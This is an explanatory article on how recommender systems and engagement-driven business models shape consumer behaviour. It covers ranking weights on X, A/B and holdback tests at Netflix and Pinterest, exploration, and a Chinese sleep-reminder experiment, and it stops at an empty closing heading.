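# How recommender systems and attention-maximising products shape consumer behaviour

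## What recommender systems are and why platforms seek attention

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person, such as videos, songs, posts, films, news stories or products, by predicting how that person will respond. Recommender systems arrange Netflix's home page and the feeds of TikTok, Instagram and Facebook, and they choose much of what online shops display. The companies that run them mostly earn more when people watch more, return more often or buy more, and they tune the software accordingly. Experiments provide some good evidence on how far this changes people's behaviour and whether the change benefits them, but much is still guesswork.

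People watched more than 97 billion hours on Netflix between January and June 2026, or over half a billion hours a day, according to Netflix's *What We Watched the First Half of 2026* (2026). In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), who all worked at Netflix, attribute about 80% of that viewing to recommendations. They take the 80% from a 2015 paper, and it describes where viewing came from, not how much of it the recommendations caused.

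### One evening on a video app

A woman might open TikTok at ten in the evening, meaning to look for a minute, and still be there forty minutes later, having bought a milk frother she had not been looking for. That would be a long session. Yang, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces*, analysed the viewing histories of 107 TikTok users who had donated their data, and found that the average session lasted about eight minutes. Those users still watched for between 50 and 87 minutes a day, depending on the group, because they kept coming back.

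Between ten o'clock and the purchase, the software settled several things on her behalf:

1. Which video to show first. A new user who names no interests gets a selection of popular videos, as TikTok (2023) explains in an account of its own feed. This woman has a history, so the system starts from what she has liked, shared, commented on and followed.
2. How to rank everything else. The system estimates how likely she is to take an interest in each video and gives strong evidence more weight than weak evidence. Watching a longer video to the end counts for more than living in the same country as its creator.
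3. What to make of her behaviour. She presses no buttons, but she lingers over two videos about coffee. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, in *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You*, point out that TikTok's feed draws inferences from implicit signals such as viewing time, so she has been steering it without meaning to.
4. When to change the subject. TikTok's feed generally avoids two videos in a row from one creator, and now and then it includes something outside her known interests, partly to find out how a wider audience takes to it.
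5. When to show her something for sale. Videos from TikTok Shop appear in the ordinary feeds with an orange shopping-cart symbol, and Fortune (2024) reports that both TikTok and the creator earn a commission if the product sells.

App designers can keep a video feed from ever running out. Autoplay starts the next video automatically, and infinite scroll loads more videos as the user scrolls. Neither is a recommender system, but both make a good one more effective because users see its next prediction without asking for it.

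The company records engagement, the measured use of a product, such as clicks, watch time, comments and return visits. It would presumably like to know whether a user enjoyed herself, but it cannot observe that directly, so it uses a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for enjoyment. Watch time is the usual proxy. Retention, which means whether users come back after a day, a week or a month, takes longer to measure but is arguably better, since people eventually abandon things they dislike. The proxy the company chooses becomes the ranking objective, the quantity that its engineers build the recommender system to maximise.

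Suppose the woman, asked on her way to bed how she would have liked to spend the evening, says she wishes she had stopped after five minutes. Her stated preference (what she says she wants) then conflicts with her revealed preference (what her choices suggest she wants). Neither is a fully reliable guide, because people choose things they regret and are also often wrong about themselves, even on matters of fact. Yang and colleagues, for example, cite earlier research in which TikTok users tended to overestimate how long they spent on the app.

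### Measuring what a recommendation does

If people who watch recommended videos spend 70 minutes a day on an app and people who ignore the recommendations spend 40, the extra half hour can't simply be credited to the recommender system, because keen viewers probably watch more of everything, recommended or otherwise. The causal effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the recommendation, and nobody can observe both for the same person on the same evening.

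Companies address this with an A/B test, an experiment that assigns users at random to two versions of a product and compares the results. For example, a company might keep 100,000 people on the old ranking and give another 100,000 a new one. Random assignment should give both groups the same mix of keen and indifferent viewers. If the first group averages 50 minutes a day and the second 51, the best estimate of the new ranking's causal effect is one extra minute a day, or 2%.

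Whether that one-minute gap could be luck depends on the size of the groups. If individual viewing times have a standard deviation of 40 minutes, chance typically produces a gap of about 0.2 minutes between two groups of 100,000 people, so a full minute is convincing evidence of a real effect. With 1,000 people in each group, chance typically produces a gap of nearly two minutes, so the same result would be very weak evidence. Few outsiders can enrol groups as large as 100,000, which is one reason the most precise evidence on recommender systems tends to come from the companies that own them.

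Improvements to a recommender system can have small effects on viewing. Aridor and colleagues report a holdback test, an A/B test in which a small group keeps the old system while everyone else gets the improvements. It covered 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. Those who received the improvements watched 0.37% more hours than those on the old system and played something on 0.21% more days. These figures measure the effect of about two months of tuning to a system that Netflix had already been refining for two decades. They don't measure how much people would watch with no recommendations at all. If the same 0.37% applied to all Netflix viewing in the first half of 2026, it would come to about 360 million hours, which explains why a company would pursue such small percentage gains.

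An A/B test also measures only the outcomes the company chooses to record. If it records how long people use an app but not whether they regret that time, a version that increases both use and regret will look like an improvement.

### How the business model sets the goal

The economist Herbert Simon observed in 1971 that information uses up its recipients' attention, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". In extracts reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), he concludes that a good information system should reduce the time its user spends receiving information. A recommender system partly does this by sparing people from searching through millions of videos. How its owner makes money determines whether the owner has any reason to let users keep the time they save.

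For a platform that lives on advertising, the arithmetic is roughly

revenue ≈ users × hours per user × advertisements per hour × price per advertisement.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, for example, earned $63.06 billion of its $64.60 billion revenue from advertising in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth as Free Cash Flow Swings to a Deficit* (2026). For the previous quarter, Meta (2026) reported advertising revenue of $59.4 billion and an average of 3.60 billion people using its apps each day in June. That is about 18 cents of advertising revenue per person per day.

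The same results illustrate the formula. Meta showed 14% more advertisements than a year earlier, and the average price rose by 12%. Together these imply revenue growth of about 28% (1.14 × 1.12 ≈ 1.28), close to the 27% growth in advertising revenue that Meta reported. Daily users grew by only 3%, so most of the additional advertisements went to existing users. They may have spent longer in the apps, seen more advertisements per hour, or both; Meta's release does not separate the two.

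An advertising platform can try to increase three of the four terms without finding new users, and a feed's ranking most directly affects hours per user. The natural ranking objective is therefore some combination of time spent and return visits. TikTok describes its ranking in terms of a user's likely interest in a video. TechRadar's *TikTok secret algorithm is a big 'Duh!'* says more bluntly that the algorithm "prioritizes retention and time spent". The two descriptions are compatible, since an estimate of interest based largely on viewing behaviour is close to an estimate of viewing.

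A subscription service, by contrast, earns nothing from another hour of viewing once a subscriber has paid for the month. Its revenue depends on whether subscribers cancel. If 4% cancel each month, the average subscription lasts 1/0.04 = 25 months, and at $15 a month it brings in $375. If cancellations fall to 3.8%, it lasts a little over 26 months and brings in about $395. The ideal ranking objective would be retention itself, but cancellations are rare and slow to arrive, so comparing two versions of a ranking this way could take a year. Netflix's recommender system therefore optimises for quicker signals, such as plays and thumbs-up ratings, which Aridor and colleagues describe as proxies for long-term retention.

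This restores much of the interest in viewing time that the flat fee seemed to remove. In *What We Watched the First Half of 2025* (2025), Netflix calls watch time its "best indicator of member happiness" and adds that people who watch more stay longer. The correlation may well be real, but contented subscribers might simply watch more and stay longer, so persuading a given subscriber to watch an extra hour won't necessarily make her happier or keep her subscribed. A year later, Netflix described engagement in terms of both the quality and the quantity of viewing.

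A shop earns money from sales, so it would naturally rank products by expected profit, which is the chance of a purchase multiplied by the profit on it. Suppose a shopper has a 5% chance of buying a whisk that earns the shop $2, and a 2% chance of buying a frother that earns it $8. The expected profit is 10 cents on the whisk and 16 cents on the frother, so the shop puts the frother first, even though the shopper is two and a half times as likely to buy the whisk. A shop that ranked by likelihood of purchase alone would put the whisk first, and either ranking would count as personalised.

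Three items could go at the top of the woman's screen: a string of prank clips that would hold her for twenty minutes, a drama she would want to resume next week, or the frother. Even with the same knowledge of her tastes, a pure advertising platform has reason to favour the clips, a subscription service the drama and a shop the frother. Real companies mix these business models. TikTok sells advertisements and also takes a commission on sales in its shop, so it has to decide how much a minute of her time is worth relative to a purchase.

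### Matching wants, exploiting weak self-control, changing wants

A feed that raises viewing or sales may or may not benefit the viewer. A product can change behaviour by matching wants that people already have, by exploiting weak self-control, or by changing what they want. Aridor and colleagues use a simple model for Netflix that helps distinguish these. Each title has a true value to the viewer, *U*. When the system recommends a title, she chooses as if its value were *U* + *b*, where *b* is a bonus from the recommendation. Doing something else has a value of zero.

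In matching, *U* doesn't change, and the recommendation helps her find something good. Perhaps she has been making bad coffee for years and didn't know that cheap frothers existed. Aridor and colleagues interpret the bonus this way, as the searching she no longer has to do. The fact that she wasn't looking for a frother is not evidence of manipulation on its own, because people can't look for things they have never heard of.

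Their model leaves out temptation, but it could be added. If the next video at twenty to eleven is worth −1 to her compared with going to sleep, and autoplay adds 2 to the value she acts on, she acts on +1. She keeps watching and is worse off by her own standards. Autoplay hasn't changed what she wants, but the product profits because she acts against it. The European Commission raised a similar concern in February 2026, when it objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender system (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The German broadcaster DW reports the Commission's view that a constant flow of new content can put users' brains into "autopilot mode" and weaken their self-control. The finding is preliminary, and the Commission's account of the mechanism is not a measurement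 of it.

The donated TikTok histories give some indirect support. Yang and colleagues classified participants using a questionnaire about symptoms such as withdrawal and relapse, and a question about whether they considered themselves addicted. Those classed as highly likely to be addicted watched for 37 minutes a day more than those classed as least likely. They came back sooner, every four to five hours on average compared with nine, but their sessions were no longer. This pattern looks like compulsion, but the study had 107 volunteers and no random assignment, so it cannot show that the feed caused it.

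The researchers then tried to identify users in the highly-likely-addicted group from patterns of use alone, and their best yes-or-no classifier found fewer than half of them. TikTok has far more data and could probably do better, but the result is a reason to be cautious about inferring compulsion or contentment from viewing logs alone.

Changing wants means that *U* itself changes. After a month of coffee videos, a frother that was once worth nothing to the woman might be worth a good deal to her, and she might buy it without any lapse of self-control and never regret it. This is called induced preference change, a change in what a person wants caused by what the system showed them. People acquire a taste for jazz or gardening in much the same way, so it need not be sinister, but it is very hard to detect. The sales records look the same whether she wanted the frother before the videos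 or only after them, and asking her afterwards won't help much, because by then she does want it. To show that the feed changed people's wants, a researcher would have to measure what they wanted beforehand, assign them at random to different feeds, and measure again, preferably in a setting the feed could not influence.

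## How a platform ranks a feed

Each time someone opens the main feed on X (formerly Twitter), the company's software chooses a few dozen posts from many millions. It gathers a few thousand candidates, predicts how that person would respond to each, combines the predictions into one score per post, and then adjusts the order to follow rules about variety, safety and advertisements. Other large platforms work in much the same way, but X is the easiest to follow. It is the only major social network to have published parts of its recommendation code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026).

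### Gathering the candidates

The software begins with data about the user, chiefly the accounts she follows and the posts she has recently liked, replied to and shared. Recent posts from the accounts she follows are easy to find because X keeps them in memory. Finding posts from other accounts is harder because there are far too many for a large model to process one by one, so a faster model makes a first selection.

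X (2026) describes the method in the notes accompanying its code. One part of the model converts the user's history into a list of numbers, another converts each post into a list of the same length, and the software picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Suppose each list had only two numbers, one for coffee and one for politics. A user at (0.9, 0.1) and a coffee post at (0.8, 0.2) would have a match score of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. A political post at (0.1, 0.9) would score only 0.18 and would probably not be picked. Real lists are much longer (even the miniature model that X released uses 256 numbers), and training determines what each number represents, without anyone labelling them.

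Li and Gao (2026) report in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that the 2023 system gathered about 1,500 posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed. The current code gathers a few thousand, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of that code. The software then looks up each post's text, pictures, author and video length. Before scoring, it removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, posts by people she has blocked and posts containing words she has muted.

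### Predicting what the user will do

In 2023 Twitter's main ranking model used several thousand features, facts about the user, the author, the post and their past interactions. Engineers had designed many of these features by hand. X, as Twitter is now called, claims to have removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and to rely on a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, which it adapted from the large language model Grok-1. Just as a language model predicts the next word from the words before it, X's ranking model, Phoenix, predicts a user's response to a post from the sequence of her past actions.

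The order of a user's actions gives information that a count leaves out. Suppose a man liked forty posts about camping in the spring and has liked forty about newborn babies since October. The counts are equal, but the order suggests that he would now rather see posts about babies.

The model predicts several possible reactions to each post, rather than a single quantity called relevance. In May 2026 X's notes listed 15 predictions, including the chances that the user will like, reply to, repost or click on the post, watch its video or follow its author, and the chances that the user will mark it "not interested", report it, or mute or block its author. Outside readers of later versions count 31 or about 60.

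One of the 15 concerns dwell, the time a person spends on a post before scrolling on. Like viewing time on TikTok, it is a passive signal. Twitter's 2023 formula apparently left it out, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed the omission, arguing that people can't help staring at trashy posts they would never choose to share. But in October 2026 X's owner, Elon Musk, said the company was developing models to better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). Finishing a long post is probably better evidence of interest than pausing on a picture of a car crash, though both are only proxies for interest.

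### Combining the predictions

The software now has a list of predictions for each post and needs one number to sort by. The usual method is a weighted sum:

score = Σₖ (weightₖ × predicted probability or amount of response k)

The software multiplies its prediction for each kind of response by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the weights are 1 for a like, 10 for a comment, and 0.5 for each expected minute of viewing. Post A is a pleasant video that people watch and occasionally like, and Post B is an argument.

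| Response | Weight | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.10 → 0.10 | 0.04 → 0.04 |
| Comment | 10 | 0.01 → 0.10 | 0.06 → 0.60 |
| Minutes watched | 0.5 | 2 → 1.00 | 1.5 → 0.75 |
| **Score** | | **1.20** | **1.39** |

With a comment weight of 10, the argument (B) ranks first. If the platform cuts the weight to 3, A scores 1.13 and B scores 0.97, so the video (A) ranks first. The two posts tie at a weight of about 6.2. The posts and the predictions are the same in each case, and a more accurate model would not help anyone decide whether the weight should be 3 or 10.

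Li and Gao distinguish predicting responses, which is forecasting, from setting the weights, which is "a judgment made by the platform". A company that raises the comment weight has decided that it wants more commenting and will accept somewhat less of whatever its users would otherwise have done. It may well choose the number by running A/B tests, but somebody still has to decide which result counts as a success.

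Because the score is a sum, a lot of one response can make up for the absence of another. Li and Gao call this "engagement fungibility" and argue that it helps unreliable posts, which draw more of their engagement from quick reactions. Among posts with the same total engagement in their collection of tweets about the 2024 US election, replies made up 33.0% of engagement for low-credibility sources and 46.4% for high-credibility ones. When they rebuilt the ranking system in a simulation, changing the weights did little to narrow the gap in exposure and sometimes widened it. They treat a reply as a sign of thought, but many replies seem to involve little.

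### Weights that platforms have used

Evidence of what platforms actually rank for comes from company papers, leaked documents and published code. In *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, YouTube engineers Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016) explained that they trained the ranking model to predict expected watch time because ranking by clicks tended to promote clickbait. If 10% of the people shown a video click on it and watch for an average of one minute, its expected watch time is 0.1 minutes each time YouTube shows it. A video that only 4% click on but watch for an average of eight minutes has an expected watch time of 0.32 minutes, so it ranks higher despite getting fewer clicks.

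Facebook announced in 2018 that it would favour "meaningful social interactions". In 2021, The Wall Street Journal published details of internal Facebook documents describing a points system in which a like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a significant comment thirty. The same year, The New York Times obtained a TikTok document containing a simplified formula that multiplied predicted likes, comments, playing time and plays each by a value, then added the results. It had the same form as the formula above, but the newspaper did not report the values, which would reveal TikTok's priorities.

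Twitter published ranking weights in 2023. According to Li and Gao, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1 and a like 0.5. Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, saw no reason to doubt that the published code was authentic but described it as "highly redacted" and incomplete. A second release, in January 2026, also disappointed the researchers Engadget interviewed.

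The release of 13 August 2026 was much more informative. It made the public codebase roughly 10 to 15 times larger and included the ranking weights, according to the TechCrunch report reprinted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), lists the main ones:

| Predicted response | Weight |
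|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending it by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Marking "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

The weights multiply the predicted chance that this particular viewer will like or report the post, not the number of likes or reports it already has. Some users misread this, dividing the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5 and concluding that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers added a note the next day explaining the mistake. Reports are rare, and X puts their average probability at less than a thousandth of that of a like. If a user has a 2% chance of liking a post and a 0.002% chance of reporting it, the chance of a like adds 0.01 to the score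 and the chance of a report subtracts about 0.005. Without such a large weight, the risk of a report would hardly affect the ranking.

Predicted viewing time may affect many posts' scores more than the predicted chance of a like. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* gives a weight of 0.004 for each second of predicted viewing, so ten seconds would add 0.04, as much as an 8% chance of a like. Few posts are that likely to be liked. This comparison assumes that the code measures viewing time in plain seconds, as it seems to.

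Platforms also change their weights often. By August, X had cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5, which took it from 27 times the weight of a like to 10 times. By late November, the penalty for "not interested" had risen to −55.72, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, who reads each release with the help of the AI model Claude. Mick concludes that the penalty "costs more", which is true compared with early November. But the weight of a like had also risen, to 0.708. The ratios between weights determine the order of posts, since multiplying every weight by the same number would leave the order unchanged. The penalty was worth about 86 likes in August and about 79 in late November, so it had become slightly milder relative to a like.

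Even the August release is limited as evidence. Outsiders can see how X combines its predictions and can run the ranking model themselves. But X supplied synthetic data to run it on instead of its users' histories, and some settings differ between the groups in its A/B tests, so nobody outside the company can use the code to reconstruct what a particular person saw at a particular time.

### Rules that override the score

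Phoenix scores each post without reference to the others, so if a user's favourite author has posted eight times this morning, all eight may score highly. X therefore reduces the scores of repeat appearances. The first post by an author keeps its full score, and the multiplier for the *n*th is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ⁻¹,

which gives 62.5% for the second, about 44% for the third and never less than a quarter. A further step rearranges the leading posts so that neighbours are less alike, at some cost in predicted engagement.

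X also multiplies the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75. If Post B in the invented example came from a stranger and Post A from someone the user follows, B's score would fall from 1.39 to 1.04, and A would win with 1.20. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X applies the same discount to replies and reposts from people the user follows, so a friend's original post has an advantage over a friend's repost.

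Some rules raise posts in the feed. New posts rank low in a system that learns from past responses because they have had so few. X's code can lift a recent post from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth or sixteenth place, where a few people will see it and the company can learn whether they like it.

Safety rules work mostly by removing posts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* finds that X's software selects 50 posts and shows 35, so that it has spares when a late check removes some for spam, gore or other violations. The checks are stricter for strangers' posts, so an author's followers may see a post that X never recommends to anyone else. This might explain why some people with loyal followings have stopped gaining new readers.

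In November, X added labels for posts designed to draw replies, shares or clicks. According to X's description, quoted by Mick, "predicted replies are not counted" when ranking a post with the reply label. The rule is sensible because a high reply weight gives authors a reason to end every post with "Agree or disagree?" Mick found one of the necessary switches missing from the public code, so the rule may not yet be in force.

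Advertisements go in last. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), which examined the company's 2025 code, describes a final stage that mixes them in with the ranked posts, along with modules such as suggestions of accounts to follow. An auction decides which advertisements to show, but their placement can also affect where ordinary posts appear. The 2026 code sorts posts by whether they are safe for a brand to appear beside, then moves some of them from the positions set by predicted engagement so that no advertisement appears next to an unsuitable post.

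### Generating recommendations directly

The matching method that X uses to find strangers' posts can work poorly for users with several interests. If it represents a user who loves coffee and football by one point, that point may land between the two subjects and not be close to the best videos on either. Giving each user several points helps, but engineers then have to choose the number in advance, and people differ in how many interests they have.

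TikTok's *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026), which is unrelated to the platform X, describes a system that generates the points instead. It starts from random numbers and adjusts them in small steps, guided by the user's history, until they describe the kind of video she might watch next. Starting from different random numbers may lead it to another of her interests. The system first picks a broad region of the catalogue, then a precise spot within it. Ordinary software then fetches the existing videos from TikTok's creators that are closest to that spot.

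An alternative approach gives every video a short code, and a model generates the code of the next video piece by piece, as a chatbot generates a sentence. TikTok's engineers found that X-Rec matched this approach in quality and could process about three and a half times as many requests with the same resources.

They then launched it on TikTok in two steps, as an additional source of candidates for one unnamed type of content. Engagement with that content rose by 4.15%, while general engagement rose by 0.01%. The gain could all be new engagement if that content made up only about a quarter of one per cent of the total. Otherwise, most of it probably came at the expense of other videos. The team responsible for that content would be pleased either way, but TikTok has more attention to sell only if total engagement rises.

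### From the next click to the next visit

Watch time improved on clicks because it measured what users did after choosing a video. Retention covers a longer period, but return visits, like cancellations at Netflix, are too infrequent and come too late to make a good training signal. By the time a user comes back, she may have seen hundreds of recommendations, any of which could have encouraged or discouraged her return.

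Reinforcement learning, which means training a system by rewarding the outputs that score well on a chosen measure, is the natural tool for delayed results. Engineers could set the reward *R* at 1 when the user comes back within a week of a recommendation and 0 when she doesn't, and train the system to maximise

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

over a series of recommendations. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a return after the third recommendation would be worth 0.81. The system could then learn to pass up a click now for the sake of several visits later.

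This is difficult on a large platform. It takes a lot of interaction data, the system has to choose among millions of items, and a reward that works for a home page may not suit a search page. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, therefore tried something simpler at Pinterest, an app for browsing and saving pictures called Pins. They looked for actions within a session that predict whether users will come back, and rewarded the ranking model for those actions.

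Researchers studied people who had used Pinterest on no more than one day in each of the previous two weeks. They used a model to predict, from a single day's behaviour, who would be active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. About 4% were. Given one person who became more active and one who didn't, the model picked the right one 65 to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

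People's actions predicted their later activity better than how much they saw. People who saved Pins, followed a trail from one related Pin to another, or explored several subjects in depth tended to be more active later. Skimming many subjects also predicted more activity at first, but it predicted less once the researchers controlled for the number of Pins each person had seen. These findings are correlations. People about to take up Pinterest as a hobby might save more Pins even if saving doesn't make them more active later.

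Wang and colleagues turned these patterns into what they call downstream rewards. Suppose a user opens a picture of a kitchen and then a series of related Pins, and saves the second and fourth, counting the kitchen as the first. If each save is worth 1 and the discount is 0.8 per step, the kitchen Pin gets a downstream reward of 0.8 + 0.8³ ≈ 1.31. The ranking model learns to predict this reward for new Pins, and the prediction becomes another term in the weighted sum.

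At Pinterest, a search program tries different combinations of weights, and engineers choose settings that improve measures related to retention while leaving immediate engagement roughly unchanged. The engineers no longer have to decide how much a save is worth relative to a click, but they still set the search's goal.

The team ran A/B tests of the rewards on 1.5% of Pinterest's traffic, mostly for three to four weeks. Rewarding Pins that led to later downloads and screenshots raised the number of "successful sessions" by 0.36% and total time in the app by 0.10%. Rewarding Pins that led to saves raised successful sessions by 0.16% and weekly users by about 0.1%. The increase in weekly users is the best evidence that the method affects retention. A session counts as successful even if the user only runs a search or opens a Pin, so that measure would rise whether people were finding what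 they wanted or searching repeatedly because they weren't.

Another reward was meant to broaden people's interests. When a user engaged with a Pin unlike her established interests, the engineers gave that example double weight in training. The share of weekly users who engaged with at least two kinds of content rose by 0.18%. This may be discovery, as Pinterest would presumably call it, but the test can't distinguish interests the recommendations uncovered from ones they created.

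Pinterest users often open a Pin and leave it almost at once. Wang and colleagues treated a visit of under a second with no useful action afterwards as a sign of a bad recommendation, and added a penalty for Pins likely to cause one. Engagement on the home page improved overall, so a company that looked only at the home page would have kept the penalty. But over a longer period, retention and engagement declined among less frequent users, and the penalty also reduced engagement in other parts of the app. Less frequent users look at Pins more quickly, so the system had counted many of their normal glances against a Pin. When the team cut the limit to half a second for these users and adjusted the weights again, successful sessions rose by 0.16%, time in the app rose by 0.35%, and the decline disappeared.

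## How feeds learn from users and may change their tastes

A recommender system learns from how people respond to the items it shows them, so it learns almost nothing about how they would respond to other items. Suppose a man would play 30% of the gardening videos he was shown, but the system estimates 5% because he skipped the first two. It then ranks gardening videos low, so he sees hardly any, and the next round of training has too little data to correct the estimate. Meanwhile, his feed fills with football videos, which he plays 15% of the time, and the system gets better at choosing football videos for him.

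Recommendations shape behaviour, and that behaviour trains the next recommendations. This feedback loop corrects overestimates of a user's interests much better than underestimates. If the system overestimates someone's interest in gardening, it shows them a lot of gardening content, they skip it, and the estimate soon falls. An underestimate can last for years, because the system stops showing the content that would reveal the user's interest.

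### Exploration

The usual remedy is exploration, which means showing people some items of uncertain appeal to find out whether they like them. One common method ranks items by an optimistic estimate of their appeal instead of the best estimate. Suppose viewers played an established video in 12% of 10,000 showings and a new video in two of 20, or 10%. The best estimate favours the established video. But 20 showings are too few for a reliable estimate, and if the system adds two standard errors to each figure, the new video scores about 23% and the established one under 13%, so the system shows the new video. If viewers were still playing it 10% of the time after 1,000 showings, its score would have dropped to about 12%, and the system would rank the established video higher.

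*Online Matching* (2023) describes a system of this kind for a video platform. It tests up to about a million recent uploads and picks at random from the five with the highest optimistic estimates. Many of these videos will be worse than what their viewers would otherwise have seen, and the testing mostly benefits later viewers.

An experiment in *PIE* (2023) compared four groups of users to separate the effect of showing unfamiliar videos from the effect of training the system on exploration data. The first group had neither. The second saw unfamiliar videos, but the system did not learn from their responses. The third saw none, but had a system trained on exploration data. The fourth had both. On a measure of connections between users and creators, the second group gained 0.55%, the third showed no change and the fourth gained 3.50%. Exploration therefore seems to have helped mainly because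 the system learned about the particular people who saw the unfamiliar videos. The fourth group's total viewing and retention did not change detectably.

An ordinary A/B test can miss some of the benefit of exploration. If users in the test group discover a good new video, the system will start recommending it to the control group too, and the difference between the groups shrinks. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) therefore divided the videos as well as the users, so that each group's discoveries stayed in its own catalogue. Over three months on a large short-video platform, it found that exploration widened the range of videos people could discover, and that a wider range improved users' long-term experience. *PinEqualizer* (2026) describes another design, used at Pinterest. Pinterest gives one group only Pins that existed before the experiment began. It gives everyone else new Pins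 too, but removes an equal number of Pins at random so that neither group has the advantage of a bigger catalogue.

*Online Matching* reports that recommending new videos found through exploration increased daily users by 0.04% in a holdback test lasting several weeks. The gain is small in percentage terms, but would amount to 400,000 people on a service with a billion daily users. Creators also benefit. *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (2023) reports that creators uploaded more when a platform reserved a slot for new videos, while short-term engagement fell only slightly.

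### The sleep-reminder experiment

A platform can also explore by accident. In 2022 one of China's largest short-video platforms, with over 400 million daily users, ran a campaign to persuade people to go to bed. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, found that the campaign had the opposite effect and kept users up.

Twenty-eight celebrities, mostly actors and singers, recorded friendly clips, generally under thirty seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May, the platform added a fixed bonus to the ranking scores of these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of users. This made a clip more likely to appear but did not guarantee it, and the bonus stopped for each user once one clip had appeared. The other 90% had the normal ranking. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users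 from each group, all active on the first day.

During the campaign, the treatment group used the app 14.75% more between 1 and 5 a.m. than the control group, and 2.18% more overall. The late-night effect then faded slowly:

| Week | Effect on late-night use | Effect on total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +13.82% | +2.07% |
| 1 week after | +6.93% | +0.86% |
| 4 weeks after | +4.95% | +0.94% |
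| 6 weeks after | +4.80% | +0.85% |
| 8 weeks after | +3.60% | None detected |

These campaign-week figures differ slightly from those above because Luo and colleagues calculated them by week instead of by day. The late-night effect is very unlikely to be chance, even in week eight. The effect on total use is much less certain. After the campaign it was small compared with the statistical noise, and it was undetectable from week seven.

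About 18.5% of the treatment group saw a reminder clip, compared with 2.3% of the control group, so the campaign reached roughly one extra person in six. If the whole effect came through those people, their late-night use rose by 93% during the campaign. Typical users of the platform see about 400 videos a day, or 3,200 over the eight days, and at most one of those was there because of the bonus. It is unlikely that one short clip nearly doubled anyone's late-night viewing through its content alone.

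Luo and colleagues argue that the clips revealed a taste that the system had not been serving. In their model, the system has an old estimate *m* of how much a user likes celebrity content, and her true taste is *θ*. After new evidence, the estimate becomes

(1 − ω)m + ωθ,

where ω, between 0 and 1, is larger when the evidence is more informative. Changing the feed has costs, so the platform leaves it alone unless the estimate moves by more than some threshold. Luo and colleagues call the range of smaller movements the "inaction zone".

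Suppose *m* is 0.1, *θ* is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.1. Ordinary use of the app gives little information about a taste that the feed rarely serves, so ω might be only 0.1. The estimate would then move by 0.04 and the feed would stay the same. A campaign that boosts a clip is, in effect, forced exploration. If it raised ω to 0.5, the estimate would move by 0.2, and the user would start to see more of what she likes and keep seeing it after the bonus ended.

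They checked this account against simpler ones. The extra viewing outlasted the campaign, and the mix of videos in people's feeds changed. If the clips had worked through novelty, the extra viewing should have been concentrated on the clips themselves and faded with them. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games' share of recommendations was 3.9% larger in the treatment group than in the control group, and anime's was 2.5% larger, while the shares for books and cars were smaller. Categories tended to gain more if, before the experiment, they had appeared often in the feeds of people who liked celebrity content. The campaign had no detectable effect on live-stream viewing, which the short-video ranking does not control, so the celebrities had probably not just made people like the app more.

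The clips might still have worked as advertisements for celebrity content. In almost every category, people became more likely to play the videos they saw, but this increase had no clear relation to how closely a category was linked to celebrities. Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that the system got better at choosing videos within each category, though they cannot entirely rule out advertising.

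These checks make novelty an unlikely explanation, but the evidence that users had a hidden taste for celebrities is weaker. Celebrity entertainment made up about 2% of recommendations, and after the campaign its share rose by only 0.58% of that 2%. At 400 videos a day, this is one more celebrity video every three weeks. Even if the whole rise went to the one person in six who saw a clip because of the campaign, each would get about two more a week, which is hardly enough to make them stay up later. The system may have learned something broader about these users, as the changes in games and anime suggest.

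The time of day might also explain those changes. The platform's ranking takes it into account, and the campaign had moved viewing into the small hours. If people prefer games to car reviews at 2 a.m., the mix would shift without the system learning anything new about them. Staying up late could also have become a habit. Luo and colleagues reject habit as an explanation because it would repeat old viewing patterns rather than reshape the feed across 38 categories, but the time of day could account for at least part of the reshaping.

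People who had not used the app at night in the week before the campaign used it about 2% less at night during the campaign, although this result is close to what chance could produce. The reminders may have worked a little on people who were not already staying up. The study did not measure how well people slept or whether they were glad to have watched the extra videos, and it does not show whether the system found tastes they already had or gave them new ones.

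### Why a long horizon might favour changing people

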